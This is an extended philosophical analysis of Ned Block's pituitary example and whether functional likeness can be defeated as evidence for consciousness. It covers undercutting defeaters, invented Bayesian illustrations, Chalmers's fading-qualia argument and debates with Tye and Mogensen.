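# Functional Evidence for Consciousness When the Mechanisms Are Unconscious in Humans

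## Block's pituitary example and the problem it belongs to

Ned Block's pituitary example is a one-paragraph thought experiment about evidence for consciousness, from *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002). Block, a philosopher, imagines a being whose everyday psychology works like a person's. When injured, it winces, complains, wants the injury to stop and avoids the cause next time. Someone then discovers that the brain state that does the job of pain in this being is of a kind that people also have. In people, however, that kind of state only regulates the pituitary, a small gland at the base of the brain that releases hormones, and involves no feeling.

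Block concludes that this discovery would "cancel or at least weaken" the reason that the being's likeness to us had given for thinking it conscious. He adds that the discovery would not prove the being unconscious.

Much of our evidence about other minds comes from what they do and how their states seem to lead to one another, and this being provides the same kind of evidence. In Block's example, learning about the mechanism weakens that evidence, even though the behaviour was not faked and the being resembles us as closely as it seemed to.

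### Experience, roles and realizers

Block uses "conscious" in one of its several senses, phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), he distinguished it from access consciousness, which is the availability of a state's content for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. The being in the pituitary example has access consciousness, since it reasons about its injury and reports it, but it is unclear whether there is anything it is like for it to be injured. In this report, "conscious" without a qualifier means phenomenally conscious.

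This sense of the word does not require introspection. If two people are in pain and only one is attending to the fact, both have conscious states. Pain in this sense also cannot be unconscious, so Block refers to the being's "functional analog" of pain, which leaves open whether the state is actually pain.

A state's functional role is its pattern of causes and effects. Very roughly, pain's role is to be caused by damage and to cause distress, wincing and a wish for relief. The realizer is whatever physical state plays that role in a given being. Block explains the difference with sleeping pills. A pill is "dormitive" if it has some property that causes sleep. Being a barbiturate is one such property, so it is one realizer of dormitivity. A sleeping pill with quite different chemistry would have a different realizer.

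Block then distinguishes realising a role from constituting a mental state. Ersatz pain, if it is possible, would have all of pain's causes and effects but no feeling. A neural state that played pain's role in a being with ersatz pain would realise that role without constituting pain. The pituitary state realises the pain role in the imagined being, but whether it constitutes pain there is an open question.

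Block calls the being a superficial functional isomorph of us, or superficial isomorph for short. Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar reproduce a fuller description in their *Introduction* to a 2019 volume of essays on Block. On that description, every human mental state, input and output has a counterpart in the isomorph, and so does every causal relation among them that belongs to common-sense psychology. For example, the isomorph's analogue of pain makes it moan, because everyone knows that pain makes people moan. But the isomorph need not obey the Weber–Fechner law, which hardly anyone knows. According to that law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli grows as the stimuli get stronger. A *merely* superficial isomorph matches us only in what common sense specifies and in whatever follows from that by logic or by laws of nature.

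Ian Phillips, reviewing *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* (2022), contrasts this with a psychofunctional isomorph, which shares every causal relation that a complete scientific psychology would specify. Block's pituitary example needs a brain that works very differently from ours, and such a brain could more easily fit the looser, common-sense description than the scientific one. The common-sense description is somewhat vague, and Block admits that he has not said which facts about the mind count as common sense.

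### Realism about consciousness, and physicalism by default

Whether the discovery about the pituitary state could matter depends on what consciousness is, or at least on how anyone could find out. Block divides the field in two.

Deflationism is the view that philosophers can, without empirical research, analyse consciousness in other terms, usually function, representation or thought, or at least state a sufficient condition for it. David Lewis is Block's example of a deflationist. For a deflationist who favours function, any being with a state that plays the role of pain is in pain. On this view, which part of the brain plays that role is a question for physiologists and doesn't affect whether the being is in pain.

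Phenomenal realists hold that consciousness is real and deny that any such analysis of it is available. They therefore have to allow that someone could know every functional fact about a being and still not know whether it is conscious. Block accepts that researchers could discover that consciousness is some physical property, or even a functional one that a finished psychology would describe. He objects to people who claim to know this beforehand by reflecting on the concept.

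Block is a phenomenal realist and a naturalist. By naturalism he means the default view that consciousness, and the similarities between conscious states, have a scientific nature. A view is the default if it is the only one that background considerations give rational grounds for tentatively believing. The relevant sciences are physics, chemistry, biology, the theory of computation, and the parts of psychology that do not explicitly bring in consciousness. He excludes the rest of psychology because otherwise the scientific nature of consciousness could turn out to be consciousness. He groups the sciences he includes as "physical", so his naturalism amounts to physicalism held as a default, which further argument or evidence could override. He thinks the indirect evidence for physicalism is impressive and the direct evidence is slight.

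### The Harder Problem

The Hard Problem of consciousness is to explain why the neural basis of an experience is the basis of that experience, rather than of another or none. Block's Harder Problem concerns other minds, in particular a being that matches us in function but has a fundamentally different physical makeup. A phenomenal realist has to treat its consciousness as an open question, and Block thinks that nobody currently has even a conception of the evidence that would settle it. A naturalist starts by expecting conscious beings to share some physical nature, and this being seems to lack ours, so the naturalist's default leans towards saying that it is not conscious. Anyone who holds both views, as Block does, has to call the question open while holding a default answer that they have no idea how to check. Block describes this as a tension or a discomfort, not a contradiction. He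 concludes that if phenomenal realism and naturalism are both right, and if we set aside general scepticism about other minds, then we are stuck with the discomfort. A deflationist can accept this conditional and take it as a reason to give up phenomenal realism.

Block introduces the problem with Lieutenant Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In the episode "The Measure of a Man", a court has to decide whether a scientist may switch Data off and dismantle him without knowing whether he can be put back together. Block treats Data as a merely superficial isomorph, setting aside the ways in which he reasons better than people and feels less, and supposes for the sake of example that his brain consists of silicon chips. Data shares our functional properties but has a different physical basis, the reverse of Thomas Nagel's bat, which shares our mammalian physical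 basis of sensation but differs from us in function. Pautz and Stoljar report that on Block's view Data can have beliefs and desires, because the right functional properties are enough for those, but whether he has experiences remains open.

Block says that readers who dislike science fiction can think of an octopus, which raises the same issue less cleanly because it also differs from us in function.

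Block's argument has four premises, and the pituitary example belongs to the second.

Block's first premise is that we have no reason to think a being like Data is impossible. More precisely, we have no reason to believe that some deep physical property is common to all and only the possible realizations of our superficial functional organisation, and no reason to believe that nobody could find or make a merely superficial isomorph. The wording is deliberately cautious. Block and Jerry Fodor had claimed in 1972 that there were empirical grounds for supposing that physically different systems can share our functional organisation, but in 2002 Block claims only that there are no grounds for doubting it.

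Block's second premise is that superficial functional equivalence to us is a defeasible reason for attributing consciousness. He expects no disagreement that it is a reason, though he does not claim that it is conclusive or that anyone can know a priori that it is a reason at all. He also claims that the reason is defeasible, meaning that we could learn something that would take away its force.

Everyone accepts a weak version of the claim that functional evidence for consciousness can be defeated. If English sentences are coming out of a box, that is some reason to think there is a conscious speaker inside. Finding a recording inside removes that reason, because we learn that the box never had the functional organisation of a speaker. Deflationists can agree with this. Block makes the stronger claim that we could remain quite certain of the functional equivalence and still learn something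 that cancels the reason it gave us. Deflationists will deny this, and Block needs an example to support it.

### The passage step by step

*The Journal of Philosophy* published Block's paper in August 2002, and *The Philosopher's Annual* reprinted it for that year. An expanded version came out in *Disputatio* in 2003 as his *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2003*, and MIT Press included a slightly expanded text in a 2007 collection of his papers. The choice of version makes no difference for the pituitary passage, which differs between *The Philosopher's Annual* and the 2007 reprint only in spelling and punctuation.

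In 2007 Block added to his definition of phenomenal realism that people's grasp of their own conscious states can be incomplete and mistaken. If so, people might also be wrong about which of their brain processes involve experience, and the pituitary example relies on sorting those processes correctly.

Block first supposes that conscious processes in humans differ neurophysiologically from unconscious ones in kind, and not just in complexity. He offers no evidence for this, but the supposition matters to his example. If our conscious processes were only larger or more intricate arrangements of unconscious ones, finding the "unconscious" sort in the isomorph would tell us little, because consciousness in us would also consist of enough of that sort, suitably arranged.

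Block then gives the processes that regulate body temperature, blood pressure, heart rate and blood sugar as examples of unconscious processes. He counts them as unconscious because they can continue in people in an irreversible vegetative coma. He mentions regulation of the pituitary only two sentences later, but evidently takes it to belong with the others.

Block then supposes we discover that *all* of the isomorph's brain states are of kinds that in people are the neural bases *only* of unconscious states. "All" matters because if a few of the isomorph's states were of kinds that underlie experience in people, one could suspect that its experience lay there. "Only" matters because if the pituitary-regulating state sometimes underlay a feeling in people, finding it in the isomorph would be no reason for doubt. Block's example is the isomorph's analogue of pain, but the discovery covers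 its whole brain.

Block does not explain how a state that controls a gland could play the role of pain, but the state must be wired up differently in the isomorph. A neural state's effects depend a good deal on its connections, and this one must receive signals from damaged tissue and drive speech, memory and the limbs. So "the same state" has to mean the same in its internal character, whatever that is, and not in its connections. Block's first premise does not guarantee that such rewiring is possible, because silicon might be able to play the pain role even if pituitary-regulating tissue could not. He could reasonably reply that he has no more reason to doubt that the tissue could play it than that silicon could.

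Block concludes that the discovery would "cancel or at least weaken" the reason to think the isomorph is conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you would have given a one in ten chance that a being you knew nothing about was conscious, and that the isomorph's likeness to people raised this to nine in ten. You should return to about one in ten if the discovery cancels the reason, or end up somewhere in between if it only weakens it. You should go below one in ten only if the discovery were itself evidence that the being is unconscious, and Block's wording doesn't imply that. He never says whether he prefers "cancel" or "weaken", but "at least" suggests that he is sure only of the second.

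He explains in a parenthesis why the discovery would not be proof. The contexts of the realizers differ, since the pituitary-regulating state occurs among different states in the isomorph than in us, and a state that is unconscious in one context might be conscious in another. He introduces this with "for example", so he seems to think there are other reasons, though he gives none.

The pituitary example is modest compared with other thought experiments in the field, including Block's own. In his best-known one, from 1978, the people of China, connected by two-way radio, act as the brain of an artificial body for an hour, and Block asks whether this system would have experiences at all. Many readers feel strongly that it would not. Phillips points out that Block called this only a prima facie doubt and warned that such intuitions are fallible. The pituitary example does not depend on that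 intuition, because someone who has no idea whether the isomorph is conscious can still agree that there is now less reason to think it is.

Block says he wants the example to justify his second premise by showing a defeater (a finding that removes or reduces the support a piece of evidence gives to a conclusion). He also wants it to motivate a tighter description of Data. The Harder Problem needs a being whose consciousness the evidence neither supports nor counts against, and Data would not be such a being if his silicon brain turned out to copy the workings of our blood-sugar control. So when Block assumes the overlap, he warns that the assumption is temporary, and straight after the passage he adds stipulations to Data's description that rule it out. He does not mention the pituitary again. The objections he later answers at length are mostly about Data, and he gives the example no separate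 defence.

### The argument in numbered form

Spelled out, the reasoning of the passage is this.

- P1. Superficial functional equivalence to us is a reason for thinking a being conscious.
- P2. In humans, the processes that underlie conscious states differ in kind, and not only in complexity, from those that underlie only unconscious states.
- P3. A certain superficial isomorph's analogues of conscious states all have realizers of kinds that in humans underlie only unconscious states.
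- P4. Learning that a being's realizers are of such kinds removes or reduces the support that its functional equivalence gives to the claim that it is conscious, even though the realizers' surroundings differ from ours and even though the equivalence itself is not in doubt.
- C1. So, once we have learned P3, the isomorph's functional equivalence gives us less reason to think it conscious than it did before, or no reason.
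- C2. So the reason in P1 is defeasible in Block's strong sense.

Block's second premise combines P1, which is uncontroversial, with C2, which is controversial. He asks us to suppose P2 and P3. He never states P4 as a separate claim, but one has to believe it to get from the discovery he describes to his verdict.

P4 is therefore the premise that needs the most scrutiny. A deflationist who thinks that the right functional role suffices for pain will reject it, since on that view nothing about realizers could reduce the support, and the example offers no new reason to reconsider. A phenomenal realist will probably find P4 plausible, but might have granted C2 without the example, because anyone who thinks the functional facts can leave consciousness open should already expect that other facts could bear on it. For the phenomenal realist, the example adds a particular finding, of a sort that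 a physiologist could in principle make, that would cancel the support.

C2 requires only an imaginable case, so we can argue for it by merely supposing P2 and P3. To draw C1 about an actual creature, we would have to establish P2 by studying people and P3 by studying the creature's nervous system. We would also have to adjust P1, because no actual creature is known to match us in every respect that common sense picks out.

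## Whether functional evidence can be cancelled at all

P4 implies that the isomorph's likeness to us can stop being evidence that it is conscious, even though the likeness remains. Epistemologists have studied how facts can stop being evidence in this way, mostly using examples unrelated to consciousness.

### Undercutting and rebutting

John Pollock, an American epistemologist, distinguished undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones. An undercutting defeater weakens the support that evidence gives a conclusion without being evidence against the conclusion. In his best-known example, an object looks red to someone, which gives her a reason to believe that it is red. She then learns that it is lit by red lights, which she knows can make things look red when they are not. The object would now look red to her whether it was red or white, so its looking red is no longer much of a reason to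 believe that it is red. But the lights are not evidence that it is some other colour, since a red thing can stand under red lights as easily as a white one. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as the word of a friend who saw the object in daylight and says that it is white.

Learning about the lights only returns her to how confident she was, before looking, that the object is red. If she also has a receipt that describes it as red, the receipt is still as strong evidence as it was. The friend's report could make her less confident than she was before looking, and she would also have to weigh it against the receipt.

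Block's recorded voice and his pituitary example both resemble the red lights, but they undermine different inferences. Someone who hears English coming from the box infers from the sentences that something in it has the functional organisation of a speaker, and from that organisation that it is conscious. The recording undermines the first inference. The second is still as good as before, but it doesn't apply because nothing in the box has that organisation. In the pituitary example, the first inference stands, and the discovery undermines the second if it undermines either.

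Block mostly uses terms that suggest undercutting. He writes that the reason can be "disarmed" and its evidential value "cancelled". He also writes of unmasking a creature's consciousness, which sounds more like finding out that it isn't conscious, but when he judges the example he claims only a loss of support.

The overlap works as the red lights do only if it gives us reason to think that the isomorph could have its organisation whether or not it felt anything. It gives us some reason, because the state that plays the role of pain in the isomorph is of a kind that operates in people without any experience, and perhaps it can do so in the isomorph too. But anyone can check that red light makes white things look red by holding white paper under it, whereas nobody has seen a pituitary-regulating state play the role of pain in a being already known to feel nothing. Our evidence that such states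 are unconscious comes only from cases where they play a different role.

The overlap might also be a rebutting defeater. If the only thing you knew about a creature was that all its brain processes were of the kinds that control glands and blood sugar in people, you might well think it less likely to be conscious than a creature about whose brain you knew nothing. If so, the overlap is itself evidence against consciousness, and one discovery can be both a rebutting and an undercutting defeater. Block's view is compatible with this. He ranks a mere "reason for believing" below a "ground of rational belief", which is strong enough to allow knowledge, and he puts rational certainty above both. He allows that Data's silicon brain may be a reason to regard him as lacking consciousness, but denies that it is a ground of rational belief. He doesn't place the overlap on this scale, but it could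 be the same sort of weak reason.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the prior probability that a being is conscious is 0.2, and a conscious being is eight times as likely as an unconscious one to be a superficial isomorph of us. The odds that the being is conscious start at 1 to 4. Learning that it is a superficial isomorph multiplies them by 8, which gives 2 to 1, or a probability of about 0.67. All the numbers in this example are invented.

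Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 beings are conscious and 8,000 are not, and that 1,600 of the conscious beings and 800 of the unconscious ones are isomorphs. A randomly chosen isomorph is then conscious with probability 1,600/2,400, which is again 0.67.

Now we learn that the isomorph in front of us has the overlap. Suppose the overlap taken alone is neutral, so that someone who learned of it without knowing about the isomorphism would stay at 0.2. Its effect on our estimate depends on how common it is among conscious isomorphs compared with unconscious ones. Suppose 320 of the 800 unconscious isomorphs (40 per cent) have it.

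| How likely the overlap is for a conscious isomorph, compared with an unconscious one | Conscious isomorphs with the overlap | Unconscious isomorphs with the overlap | Probability of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 as likely | 160 | 320 | 0.33 |
| 1/8 as likely | 80 | 320 | 0.20 |
| 1/40 as likely | 16 | 320 | about 0.05 |

At 1/8, the overlap fully undercuts the functional evidence. Isomorphs with the overlap make up 4 per cent of the conscious beings (80 of 2,000) and 4 per cent of the unconscious ones (320 of 8,000), so belonging to this group is no evidence either way. At 1/4, the overlap weakens the functional evidence without cancelling it, and the probability that the isomorph is conscious is between 0.2 and 0.67. At 1/40, that probability falls below its starting value of 0.2, as it would with a rebutting defeater.

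The 1/40 case is odd if the overlap taken alone is neutral, because the being's likeness to us would then have to count against its being conscious once we knew about the overlap, and it is hard to see why it should. It makes more sense to drop the assumption of neutrality here. We get the same 0.05 if the overlap alone is five times as common among unconscious beings as among conscious ones and also cancels the functional evidence.

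We therefore can't tell from the final probability alone which kind of defeater we have. We could also reach 0.2 if the overlap alone counted eight to one against consciousness while the functional evidence kept its full strength of eight to one in favour. The two would then cancel out like the testimony of two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other, which is rebuttal without undercutting. To distinguish the cases, we would have to ask how strongly the functional evidence supports consciousness in beings that we already know have the overlap. It would give no support there if the overlap undercuts completely, but would keep its full strength if the overlap only rebuts.

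To choose among the ratios directly, we would need to know how often an organisation like ours comes with experience when it runs on the kind of states that regulate the pituitary. That would require a sample of such beings and knowledge of which ones were conscious. Humans can't provide that sample, because these states never play the role of pain in us.

Block describes the same obstacle for laws of consciousness. He says that in all the human senses, the intensity people report is the strength of the stimulus raised to some power, which differs from sense to sense. His examples include brightness and how full the mouth feels when stuffed with wads of paper. If Data's reports did not fit this law, the reason might be that he has no experiences, or that the law belongs to the human realizer and conscious beings with other realizers need not obey it. Block argues that we could not decide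 between these explanations without already knowing whether Data is conscious.

The only other way to estimate the ratio is from a theory of why the human processes are unconscious. If they are unconscious because of what happens inside them, the ratio should be low, because the same thing happens inside the isomorph's processes. If they are unconscious because they don't feed into speech, memory and planning, the ratio should be close to 1, because the isomorph's processes do feed into all of these. Until somebody has such a theory, any particular ratio is a guess, though Block's "at least weaken" requires only that it be below 1.

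### The deflationist's denial

So far the example has assumed that some isomorphs are unconscious. For a deflationary functionalist, who thinks that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, the example's 800 unconscious isomorphs are a contradiction in terms. On this view, there are no unconscious isomorphs to compare the conscious ones with, so once we are sure of the organisation, the probability of consciousness is 1 and no finding about realizers can lower it. Similarly, someone who learns that a clock runs on a battery rather than a spring has no reason to doubt that it is a clock.

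A deflationist can also explain why Block's example might seem convincing. Real glandular tissue doesn't make anyone complain about an injury. When we hear that it does in the isomorph, we may suspect that the isomorph is a clever fake without our organisation. This suspicion concerns the first of the two inferences, so a deflationist can share it. Block stipulates that the isomorph does have our organisation, but people sometimes lose track of stipulations. This seems to me a good reason to be cautious about relying on our reaction to the example. A phenomenal realist will answer that she still doubts the isomorph is conscious even when she keeps the stipulation in mind.

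Deflationists need a positive case for their view as well. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers discusses several attempts, mostly analogies, to defend "type-A materialism", the view that once we have explained what a system does, there is nothing left to explain about its consciousness. Daniel Dennett imagines a vitalist who insists that there is a hard problem of life beyond the problems of reproduction, growth and so on, and Paul Churchland imagines a nineteenth-century philosopher who insists on the same about light. The vitalist and the philosopher would have been wrong, so perhaps phenomenal realists are wrong too.

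Chalmers replies that the cases differ. With life, people always wanted to explain a set of functions, and actual vitalists doubted that a mere physical system could perform them. With light, a physical theory might seem to leave out only what it is like to see, which is the matter in dispute. Dennett also argues more directly that when he examines his own experience, he finds only reactions and abilities that need explaining. Chalmers finds more in his, and he concedes that there is some justice in the complaint that he, too, takes his starting point for granted. But he thinks that most people share it and that the burden of proof is therefore on Dennett. I think he is right about the analogies, but an appeal to what most people find obvious will not persuade a committed deflationist.

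In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, Sydney Shoemaker tries to offer more than an analogy, defending an argument that Block had tried to rebut. Qualia are "absent" when a state has the whole functional role of pain but no feeling. Very roughly, Shoemaker's worry about self-knowledge is that such a state would cause its owner to believe she was in pain, just as real pain does. If the feeling makes no difference even to that belief, it is unclear how any of us could know by introspection that our own pains have it.

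Block answers a similar objection by imagining two computers that perform the same computations, one with electricity and one with fluid in pipes. The fluid helps produce the hydraulic machine's output, even though the electronic machine has no fluid. In the same way, feeling could make people complain, while something else makes the isomorph complain. This answers the objection that feelings would have no effects. It is less clear that it answers the worry about self-knowledge, because the isomorph would be exactly as convinced as we are that it has feelings. Block sets scepticism aside and assumes that humans are conscious.

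Block doesn't count Shoemaker as a deflationist. According to Block, Shoemaker's assumptions imply that Data is conscious because he is functionally like us, but that none of his experiences feel like ours, because how an experience feels depends partly on its physical basis. On this view, the discovery in the pituitary example would give us a reason to doubt that the isomorph feels pain like ours when injured, but no reason to doubt that it feels something.

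Few people should be certain that deflationism is true or that it is false. Suppose someone gives it a probability of 0.3 and otherwise accepts the invented numbers above, with a ratio of 1/8. Before she learns of the overlap, her probability that the isomorph is conscious should be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.67, or about 0.77. Afterwards it should be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44. (This assumes that nothing she learns about the isomorph changes her confidence in deflationism.) So the deflationist's denial matters even to people who think it is probably mistaken, because it limits how far the overlap can lower the probability.

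### Roles that science discovers

Psychofunctionalists can accept the defeater, so accepting it doesn't require thinking that brain tissue matters. Like deflationary functionalism, psychofunctionalism identifies consciousness with a functional role, but it leaves it to psychology or neuroscience to find out which role. Block counts it as a phenomenal realist view because nobody could identify that role without empirical research.

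The role that science finds will probably include much that common sense leaves out. Block imagines psychologists discovering that pain raises the perceived pitch of sounds. If pain were only the role that common sense describes, that might help to explain why people in pain say "ouch", but it wouldn't explain the change in pitch. Block sees no good reason why the familiar effects of pain should have a different kind of explanation from the undiscovered ones. He uses the example against Superficialism, his name for the empirical hypothesis that consciousness is the organisation we share with Data. He admits that the objection may not be conclusive, but the example does suggest that a scientist looking for the role of pain would look beyond the effects that common sense recognises.

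A psychofunctionalist who meets the isomorph therefore has to infer from its common-sense role that it has the fuller, scientific role too. This is a good inference about other people, because their brains work like ours. Then she learns that the isomorph's pain role is played by a state that in people regulates a gland. Such a state might produce the wincing and complaining that common sense expects while differing from human pain in its timing, in its effects on attention and hearing, and in many other ways. Her inference is now much weaker, so she has less reason to think that the isomorph is conscious. She can reach this conclusion without treating the tissue as important in itself.

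She would stop accepting the defeater if further research showed that the pituitary-regulating state had the complete scientific role of pain. She would then think the isomorph conscious and dismiss the overlap, as the deflationist does. She treats what a being is made of as evidence about how it works, so she no longer needs that evidence once she knows how it works.

Even then, the overlap would still matter to a physicalist. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) says that functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while physicalists identify it with whatever implements the role. His example is the global workspace theory, on which a content is conscious when it is available to many systems across the brain at once. A functionalist takes consciousness to be that availability, while a physicalist takes it to be the biological phenomenon that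 makes contents so widely available in humans. Suppose that a pituitary-regulating state made contents just as widely available in the isomorph. A workspace functionalist would conclude that those contents were conscious, but a physicalist would say that the role had a different implementer and that the question of consciousness was still open.

### Replacing the pain system cell by cell

Chalmers, who isn't a deflationist either, has an argument that challenges the physicalist. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends a principle of organisational invariance, which says that if a system is conscious, then any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experience, whatever its materials. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2024) explains that a "fine-grained" description is one detailed enough to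 fix all of the system's behavioural capacities. The principle concerns what the laws of nature allow, so Chalmers can hold it while agreeing with other phenomenal realists that an unconscious duplicate is conceivable.

Chalmers supports the principle by imagining that someone replaces a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same work. We can adapt this to the pituitary example. Suppose a woman has a badly burnt hand, and a surgeon replaces one cell in the system that underlies her pain with a cell of the kind that regulates the pituitary. He connects and adjusts the new cell so that it responds to its neighbours exactly as the old one did. He repeats this, cell by cell, until he has replaced the whole system. At every stage the woman winces, begs for painkillers and says that her hand hurts terribly, because every cell sends the signals the original would have sent.

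If she no longer feels pain at the end, the pain either vanished all at once or faded. If it vanished, replacing a single cell took her from agony to no pain. Chalmers thinks this would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, unlike any found elsewhere, and that the point at which it happened would be arbitrary. If the pain faded, then halfway through she would feel a dull ache while insisting that it was as bad as ever, and on a functional account of belief she would believe this too. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person with no functional defect could be so wrong about her own experience.

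The remaining possibility is that she is in as much pain as before. If so, cells of the kind that regulate the pituitary can underlie pain when they play the functional role of pain, and learning that her pain system is made of such cells should not make anyone doubt that her hand hurts. In the numerical example, the ratio for a being like her would then be 1.

This is a serious argument against P4 as applied to the woman, but Block's isomorph is a different case. The surgeon preserved every causal relation between her cells, whereas the isomorph matches us only superficially. For example, its reaction times and the errors it makes when tired could differ from ours. The principle of organisational invariance doesn't apply to such a being, so Chalmers can accept that the overlap weakens the evidence for its consciousness, for much the same reason as the psychofunctionalist can.

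We could try to argue in the same way from a different series of cases, running from an ordinary person to Block's isomorph. Every being in the series would have to complain of pain as people do, and it would still be strange if the complaints stayed the same while the pain faded, so the argument keeps some of its force. But Chalmers relied on the claim that nothing has gone wrong with the person's functioning, and in the new series the finer details of functioning change from one case to the next. A physicalist or a psychofunctionalist could say that the person's complaints stopped matching her experience at one of those changes.

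The replacement argument also depends on where the difference between our conscious and unconscious processes lies. It is about kinds of cell, whereas Block's example is about kinds of brain state. Suppose that what distinguishes conscious processes is a pattern of activity among many cells, such as the rhythmic exchange between the cortex and the thalamus that Block borrows as an illustration from Francis Crick and Christof Koch. The surgeon has reproduced every interaction between the cells, so he has reproduced the pattern. The woman's pain then still rests on a process of the conscious kind, so she isn't an overlap case and her pain is no objection to P4. The replacement argument bears on P4 only if the difference lies inside the cells, in something that can vary while all their interactions stay the same.

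Another gap is that the surgeon has replaced only the woman's pain system, while Block's discovery covers the isomorph's whole brain. Block discusses a case in which someone connects his brain to Data's and seems to see through Data's eyes. Block says this need not show that Data is conscious, because that person's brain might be supplying whatever Data's lacks. Similarly, the rest of the woman's brain might be supplying what her new pain system lacks. The surgeon could answer this by replacing the rest of her brain too.

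### Whether experience could fade unnoticed

Some philosophers are not convinced even for exact duplicates. Mogensen reports Block's 2023 objection that a person whose experience has faded while she insists that it hasn't does seem to have a functional defect, because her introspective processes are misfiring. Chalmers says that she has no defect, since everything in her functions just as it does in a normal person. Block replies that this assumes defects depend only on fine-grained functional organisation, which is part of what is in dispute. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs clearer assumptions about introspection, but he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired it, because something bizarre is obviously going on in the half-replaced person.

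Mogensen prefers to deny that experience would have to either fade or suddenly vanish. Suppose each experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain. As a surgeon replaces neurons with chips, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it still counts as *brain* activity. For a while there is no fact of the matter about whether the person is having the original vivid experience, and she is definitely not having any other. Later, she is definitely having none. She is never definitely having a dim experience that she mistakes for a vivid one, and there is no pair of neighbouring stages for which it is true that she has the experience at the first and lacks it at the second.

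This reply would have to be changed to work for pituitary cells, because they are brain cells and their activity is brain activity throughout. It would have to be vague whether the activity was still of the *conscious kind*, and we would need a reason to think that this kind had a blurred boundary. Mogensen's version also assumes that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers and Michael Tye, deny. Mogensen thinks its greatest weakness is the assumption that experiences correspond to patterns of the whole brain.

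Tye and Block argued about fading qualia in *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* (2019). The notes to PEL's *Ep. 223* (2019), a podcast on which Block discussed Tye's chapter, describe the chapter as a variation on Chalmers's argument. According to Ian Phillips's review of the book, Tye compares three beings. The first is a "homunculi head", a system like Block's people of China, and Tye is sure that it isn't conscious, any more than a large corporation is. The second is a human whose neurons have been replaced one at a time with silicon chips, and the third is a human who has come to consist largely of tiny aliens imitating the behaviour of atoms. Tye thinks that both of these people are conscious. He concludes that whether a being is conscious depends on its history as well as its function.

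On Tye's view, someone could accept everything the replacement argument shows about the woman with the burnt hand and still accept Block's defeater. The woman started out with ordinary human pain, and that history might explain why she keeps it, but Block's isomorph need not have such a history.

In his reply, Block complains that Tye appeals to "plausibility" at every crucial point, and counts ten uses of the word and its variants. He also cites evidence from people with anosognosia for hemiplegia, who are paralysed on one side of the body and persistently deny it. Block calls this evidence a "useful corrective" to the idea, which he attributes to both Chalmers and Tye, that there could not be a massive mismatch between people's experience and their beliefs about it.

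The evidence gives him only partial support. It shows that a person can be sincerely and stubbornly wrong about something one would expect to be obvious to her. But patients with anosognosia have brain damage, so their mistakes come with an ordinary functional defect, which Chalmers's argument allows for. It would also take further argument to get from mistakes about whether one's arm can move to mistakes about how much one's hand hurts. Chalmers's claim about people without such damage therefore still stands, though I am less confident in it after reading about these patients.

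Phillips also objects that Tye never makes clear how closely his homunculi head matches a human. If it matches us only superficially, a psychofunctionalist can explain Tye's three verdicts without appealing to history, because the other two beings share our full psychological organisation and the homunculi head doesn't. If it shares that organisation too, a corporation is no longer a good comparison, and Tye has less reason to be so sure that the homunculi head feels nothing.

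Block's own explanation is that the homunculi head has no experiences because it lacks the biological mechanisms that underlie them. Pautz and Stoljar report that in the same reply he suggests that something about our biology, perhaps its "electrochemical character", is probably essential to having any experience. If he is right, replacing neurons with silicon chips could remove something consciousness requires. This gives Block a reason to resist the original fading-qualia argument, but not the version with pituitary cells, because the cells that regulate the pituitary are electrochemical too. To resist that version, he would have to find some further difference between the human processes that involve experience and those that don't.

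## How we know that a human brain process is unconscious

Block's example works only if the state that regulates the pituitary underlies *only* unconscious states in people, as P3 requires. Block's only support for this is his remark about processes that continue in an "irreversible vegetative coma".

Three kinds of evidence suggest that a process is unconscious: it persists in unresponsive patients, people never report an experience that goes with it, and people who lose the brain structure responsible for it still have experiences. For different reasons, none of these shows that the process is always unconscious.

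### Processes that nobody reports

Nobody has reported what it is like to release growth hormone, and the obvious explanation is that it isn't like anything. But in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block gave a reason to doubt that a lack of reports is enough to settle such questions.

He starts from Jerry Fodor's idea of a mental module, a part of the mind that does a specialised job and whose inner workings are closed to the rest of the mind. Early vision, for example, represents where brightness changes sharply, but people can't report those representations. To find out whether they are experienced anyway, a scientist might look at clear cases, in which people confidently report an experience, find the kind of neural state that these cases share, and then look for it inside the module. But every clear case also includes the machinery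 for reporting. If she counts that machinery as part of the kind, nothing inside the module can be conscious, but if she leaves it out, the module's states may well be. To decide, she would already have to know whether experience includes access, which is what she set out to discover.

Chemists don't have this problem with water. Nobody thinks our access to water is part of what water is, so chemists can draw conclusions even about water too far away for its light ever to reach us.

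Block replaces reporting with access because reporting is clearly not required. People with profound global aphasia have lost all language, but they still see, feel pain and make clear what they want. He then argues that experience doesn't include access either. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which people briefly see an array of rectangles. They can keep track of only about half of them, but if a cue points to any one of them just after the array vanishes, they can usually say how it was oriented. Block concludes that they experienced more than they had access to.

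If he is right, the absence of a report is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than it seemed, which makes his own 2002 list harder to defend. But the problem is limited, because a well-timed cue would have given people access to any of the rectangles, while no cue gives anyone access to hormone release. According to *Methodological Puzzle of Consciousness*, the workspace theorists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache distinguish information that is permanently inaccessible from information that could become conscious if someone attended to it. The rectangles are in the second category, and hormone release is presumably in the first.

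### Experiences that we could not notice

Derek Shiller thinks that even permanently inaccessible experiences are possible. In *Hidden Qualia*, he assumes that experiences have a felt character, and that this character is not even partly made up of our beliefs about it. He calls qualia "hidden" if introspection does not dispose us to form or change any beliefs about them. Hidden qualia could be as vivid as any other experience.

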